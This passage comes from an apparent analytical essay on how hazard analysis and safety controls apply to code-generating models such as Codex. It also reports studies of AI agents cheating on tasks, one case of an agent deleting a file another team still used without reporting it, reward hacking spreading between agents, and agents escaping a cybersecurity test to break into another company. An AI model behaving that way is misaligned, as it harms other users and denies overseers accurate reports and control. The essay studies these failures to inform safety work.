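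In the 1993 edition of its military standard, the Department of Defense similarly warned that an initial assessment of software risk "cannot rely solely on the hazard severity and probability", because past data can't show how likely a software function is to fail. It recommended considering how much control the software has over hardware and whether anyone could intervene in time. The 2012 edition requires this kind of approach. The resulting score determines how much analysis and testing the software needs, but does not measure risk.

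That approach would be hard to apply to Codex, which controlled no hardware itself. The same suggested function might end up in a game or a hospital pump, and OpenAI could not know which. Leveson also rejects part of the military solution, arguing that most software accidents come from flawed requirements, which more rigorous development does not correct.

She proposes replacing likelihood with the strength of the available controls. The best controls eliminate a cause of the hazard by design. Next are designs that make the cause less common, then measures that detect it and limit the damage, and finally training and procedures. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) goes further and defines risk by how well the controls keep a system within its safety limits, without using probability or severity. An analyst could apply the ranking of controls to Codex without guessing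 at probabilities, but would still have to judge how well each control works.

Khlaaf and colleagues used qualitative levels because, they write, quantitative analysis is not always possible for such a new kind of model. The ratings are preliminary and are meant to show how risks compare and whether a hazard is worth controlling. Leveson partly agrees with this use, since she considers the matrix suited only to ranking events. But she also cites research showing that a matrix can do worse than chance when the most severe events are the rarest. That pattern is plausible for a model that makes small mistakes every day and might one day contribute to a catastrophe. The decision table also goes beyond ranking hazards, because it specifies when a company should stop operations. The ratings are a reasonable guide to what to investigate first, but they are weak grounds for declaring a risk acceptable.

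### A separate assessment for each use

Analysts can rate only the hazards they have thought of. In 2023, while working at the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf wrote that the hazard sources in her own earlier framework were "too general" to give analysts a systematic way of finding hazards. She also wrote that it was unclear how to carry out the assessment across many different applications.

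Khlaaf's remedy borrows a concept from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. A car that can drive itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so engineers assess it for the conditions in which it will operate. She proposed doing the same for AI, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Analysts would describe each use under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the hazard arises, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. They would then work through the combinations and ask what could go wrong in each.

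One of her examples is a program that classifies images of skin cancer. The hazard is that the training data does not properly represent some groups, and the trigger is using the program on someone who isn't white. She enters human health, end user, training data, race and data under the five headings. The effect is a greater risk that the program misses a cancer or calls it benign. The Codex team's entry for bias covered "all usages" and could easily have missed this case. With separate headings for race and training data, an analyst has to consider how the two interact.

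Khlaaf rates the hazard 2B without explaining the severity or the probability, and she says that determining likelihood is beyond the scope of her paper. Her method therefore helps analysts find hazards but does not answer Leveson's objection. The severity is also debatable, because a missed skin cancer can kill, which would make the index 1B. Both ratings are "unacceptable", but if controls lowered the probability by one level, management could accept the resulting 2C, while 1C would still be unacceptable.

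Applying the method to a general-purpose model takes a lot of work. Khlaaf's starting list has 17 application areas, 8 kinds of people, 6 parts of the system, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, not counting the finer subdivisions. Taking one item from each category gives 6,384 combinations for a single application area and 108,528 for all 17. Analysts could dismiss many of these quickly, but every new use would still need its own assessment.

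Khlaaf regards this as a reason not to assess a model for every conceivable task at once. She points out that aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. OpenAI could have assessed specific uses of the API, where it reviewed applications. This would have been much harder for Copilot, because a programmer could use it to write almost anything. The method also works less well against deliberate misuse, since a group building a weapon will not keep to the uses the developer has assessed. To address this, the developer would have to detect or block use outside the approved domains.

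## Step three: choosing controls for the main hazards, and the evidence on each

Khlaaf and colleagues list many possible controls but do not rank them, because the right choice depends on the product, the model's abilities and local costs. They recommend choosing controls by the principle that the remaining risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), for which they cite Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. A developer applying this principle weighs the safety a control would add against its cost. For example, the owner of a lift with a worn door lock would be expected to buy a new lock, but not to replace the whole lift to remove a tiny remaining risk.

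The framework also divides the controls by how soon a developer could use them. "Plausible and immediate" controls need only existing technology. Long-term controls may depend on unsolved research problems or need heavy investment over the product's life.

MIL-STD-882E ranks controls by effectiveness instead, in the five steps that Gill lists. Khlaaf and her co-authors did not sort their controls this way, but some of them would fit as follows:

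| Order of preference in MIL-STD-882E | Example from the Codex controls |
|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate the hazard through design choices | Leave code for cyberattacks out of the training data |
| 2. Reduce the risk by altering the design | Fine-tune the model on a small, carefully chosen dataset |
| 3. Add engineered safety features | Limit how often users can call the model; block unsafe output |
| 4. Provide warning devices | Highlight likely mistakes in generated code |
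| 5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Document the model's limitations; set usage policies |

The first two examples are long-term controls and the other three are immediate, so a company that starts with the easiest controls will mostly start with the weaker kinds. ALARP is also hard to apply without knowing how much each control reduces risk, which the Codex team did not establish. Later evidence provides some of this information for four of the main hazards.

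### Misalignment

In the 2021 Codex paper, OpenAI's researchers tested whether bugs in a prompt led the model to write worse code than it could. They took 158 short programming problems and wrote a subtly wrong solution to 30 of them. Each prompt contained three solved examples followed by a new problem. The example solutions were all correct in one set of prompts and all subtly wrong in another.

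One of the wrong examples is a function that should list the planets between any two planets. It works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it assumes the first planet is nearer the Sun.

Codex solved fewer problems when its prompt included buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The pass rates appear only in a graph.

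The researchers called it misalignment when Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples, because it wrote better code after good ones and so clearly had the ability. Their definition also required that the model be able to tell when the user wanted correct code. They did not test this, but assumed it would be easy to train the model to recognise the instruction. They thought it unlikely that the buggy prompts were so unusual that they confused Codex, since GitHub contains a lot of code with similar mistakes.

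The trend with model size is weaker evidence than it looks. The smallest Codex model solved only 2% of the problems in the standard test, so bad examples could lower its score by at most about two percentage points. The largest solved 28.8%, so its score could drop by much more.

The researchers suggested removing buggy code from the training data, or labelling the data by quality and prompting the trained model for high-quality code. They also suggested reinforcement learning, in which people rate the model's code and the model learns to produce code they rate highly. Automated tests could help the raters. But this training rewards any code that passes the tests, so a model can learn to pass them without doing the task.

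The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's rates were 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

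Cheating on a test is a different behaviour from copying bugs, so these rates cannot show whether the 2021 problem has gone away. But some of the strongest models cheat least, which is evidence against a simple version of the researchers' 2021 prediction that misalignment would probably get worse as models grew.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is closer to the original design because it also varied what the model saw before it started work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

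This suggests that marking bad work as bad is a weak control, much like telling Codex to ignore the bugs. Keeping the bad example away from the other agents should work better, but someone has to find it first.

### Whether an aligned model is a safe one

In her 2023 paper, Khlaaf argues that AI developers confuse alignment with safety. In engineering, a system requirement describes what the people who commission a system want it to do. Alignment, she writes, is a system requirement because it means satisfying human values and intentions. Safety means preventing harm to people, property or the environment, including harm that comes from those intentions. A developer who confuses the two can therefore declare a system safe just because it does what it is supposed to do.

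The Codex analysis largely avoids this mistake. Alignment is just one of its six hazard sources, and the only published hazard rated catastrophic does not depend on misalignment. In that hazard, a hostile group asks for weapons software and the model produces it as instructed.

A defender of alignment could reply that Khlaaf's argument works best against alignment in the narrow sense, where the model does what its user wants. A model aligned with human values more broadly would refuse to help build the weapon. Khlaaf answers that values are subjective and that even a well-meant specification can have unexplored harmful effects, so a risk assessment is still necessary. That seems right, but misalignment can still cause safety failures, as when Codex copies a bug and a programmer's users lose their private data as a result.

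### Insecure code and over-reliance

The 2021 researchers also used five prompts to ask Codex for code that sets up encryption. They generated about 30,000 samples and counted how many contained either of two settings that experts agree are insecure. One was an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits, which is too easy to break. The other was the AES cipher in ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so reveals patterns.

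Codex made these mistakes in a significant fraction of cases, and larger models were not clearly better. The true rate of insecure settings was probably higher, since code that avoided both mistakes could still be insecure in other ways.

Khlaaf and her co-authors also cite *An Empirical Cybersecurity Evaluation of GitHub Copilot's Code Contributions* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021). Pearce and his colleagues had Copilot complete 89 programming scenarios and found that about 40% of the resulting 1,689 programs were vulnerable. They chose scenarios in which a well-known weakness was likely to arise, so the rate in everyday use would have been lower.

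Models released after Codex still write insecure code. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks and found a vulnerability in 45% of the results. Newer and larger models did no better. Veracode sells tools that look for such flaws. Its tests also predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to them.

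*Static analysis*, in which a program inspects code without running it, is the best established of the proposed controls. A simple rule can detect a short key or ECB mode every time. It is much less likely to detect that a hospital's booking system lets any patient open any other patient's file, because the code is valid and breaks only the hospital's own rules. The 2021 researchers made the same distinction.

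Khlaaf and colleagues also proposed formal verification to remove unsafe suggestions such as buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. But they conceded that this would not be viable for dynamically typed languages such as Python and JavaScript, which largely prevent buffer overflows anyway.

The other two controls are meant to stop programmers from "falling asleep at the wheel", as the team puts it. Highlighting generated code helps little when the model has written most of the file. Highlighting only likely mistakes is more promising, but it depends on how accurately a classifier can find them.

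Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 suggestions are insecure, and that a classifier highlights 80% of the insecure suggestions and 10% of the secure ones. It highlights 135 suggestions, of which only 40 are insecure. A programmer who checks them all will find that about seven in ten warnings are false and may start ignoring them. The classifier misses the other ten insecure suggestions, which may look safer without a highlight than they would have if there were no classifier.

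*Forced delays* between suggestions give programmers time to read the code but don't ensure that they do. They also slow down a tool that people use for its speed, which is a major drawback under ALARP.

Some evidence on over-reliance comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks, some of them with an assistant based on a Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. People who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities. These findings support the aim of highlighting and delays, but the experiment tested neither control. The 2021 researchers expected vigilance to become harder to maintain as models improved, because people have less reason to check a tool that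 is usually right.

### Misuse

In 2021, OpenAI's researchers judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware. It struggled to write code that injects commands into someone else's database or computer, but it could easily write a program that encrypts every file in a folder, which is one component of ransomware. It did worse than even basic static analysis tools at finding vulnerabilities. The researchers also monitored online forums and found no mention of people using language models to develop malware.

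That judgement no longer holds for the strongest models. The evidence includes *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute built a simulated company network with no deliberate way in and had the design reviewed for security. Both models solved it. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

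Khlaaf is less alarmed. In an interview for PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argued that large attacks of this sort still require millions of dollars' worth of computing, which mainly limits them to states that could already employ human hackers. That limit would weaken if computing became cheaper. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems, she blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident.

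With models this capable, safety depends heavily on whether they refuse harmful requests. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 models on 509 harmful programming requests. Larger models were generally less likely to comply, and models built specially for code were no safer than general ones. The models handled copyright requests better than requests for malware. However, the prompts were openly harmful, whereas a determined attacker would disguise the purpose or split the work into innocent-looking parts.

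*Rate limits* were the Codex team's main control while it was not yet confident that it had dealt with the hazards. They made sense for a model that completed one function at a time, but an agent that can finish a day's work from a single request can do a lot of damage within the same limit. The researchers warned in 2021 that rate limits and monitoring might not keep pace with more capable models.

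*Removing dangerous material from the training data* ranks higher in the military order of preference because it is meant to remove the model's ability to do harm. Khlaaf and her co-authors proposed it for libraries that help with cyberattacks, surveillance or deepfakes. They seem not to have expected it to be enough, since they also proposed training classifiers to detect users who try to get round it, for example by calling a banned library by another name.

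Even thorough data removal would probably leave a strong model with some hacking ability, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary knowledge of how software works, which a coding model also needs. Data removal is still useful for models that people can download, because users can run them without rate limits or monitoring but cannot easily undo their training. They can, however, train the models further on the missing material.

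### Economic effects

Khlaaf and colleagues predicted that code generation could displace some jobs, since code and comments are a large part of what some software developers produce. They also expected the productivity gains to concentrate power and widen inequality. People would miss the direct benefits if they lacked computers, an internet connection or technical skills, or lived in countries where the product's developer did not offer it.

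The 2021 researchers gave a small example of how concentration might happen. They prompted Codex 100 times to import a machine learning package, without specifying which one. It suggested TensorFlow six times and its rival PyTorch three times. If programmers accept such suggestions, a popular package can become more entrenched because it was already common in the training data.

The researchers were unsure how Codex would affect programmers' jobs, because programmers also spend time talking to colleagues and designing systems, which Codex could not do for them. They thought code generators might even create "the illusion of increased efficiency", if programmers wrote more code but spent the time they saved reviewing it.

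For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 developers work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The sample was small and the tools are now far out of date, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. But the developers misjudged their own speed, which is a good reason not to rely on surveys.

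For employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and colleagues, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. By mid-2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers held up. Across occupations exposed to AI, employment of young workers also fell relative to that of others at the same firm, which makes it less likely that the cause was simply trouble at particular companies. But the study was not an experiment, and firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, so they may have cut back on beginners for reasons unrelated to AI.

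The only control the Codex team proposed specifically for economic effects was more research, including tools to forecast the effects of future models. Research may help a government plan retraining, but it does not itself reduce the risk.

None of the three published ratings covers an economic hazard, and the severity categories have no measure for one. The closest match for a lost job is "consequential error", because the team's examples of that loss include people losing opportunities. But a company that replaces a programmer with a cheaper tool has not necessarily made an error. If analysts counted job losses as consequential errors anyway, a coding assistant that frequently displaced workers would be rated 2A, and its developer would have to stop operations regardless of how much everyone else gained. If they did not, the hazard would have no index, and the decision table would not require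 management to consider it.
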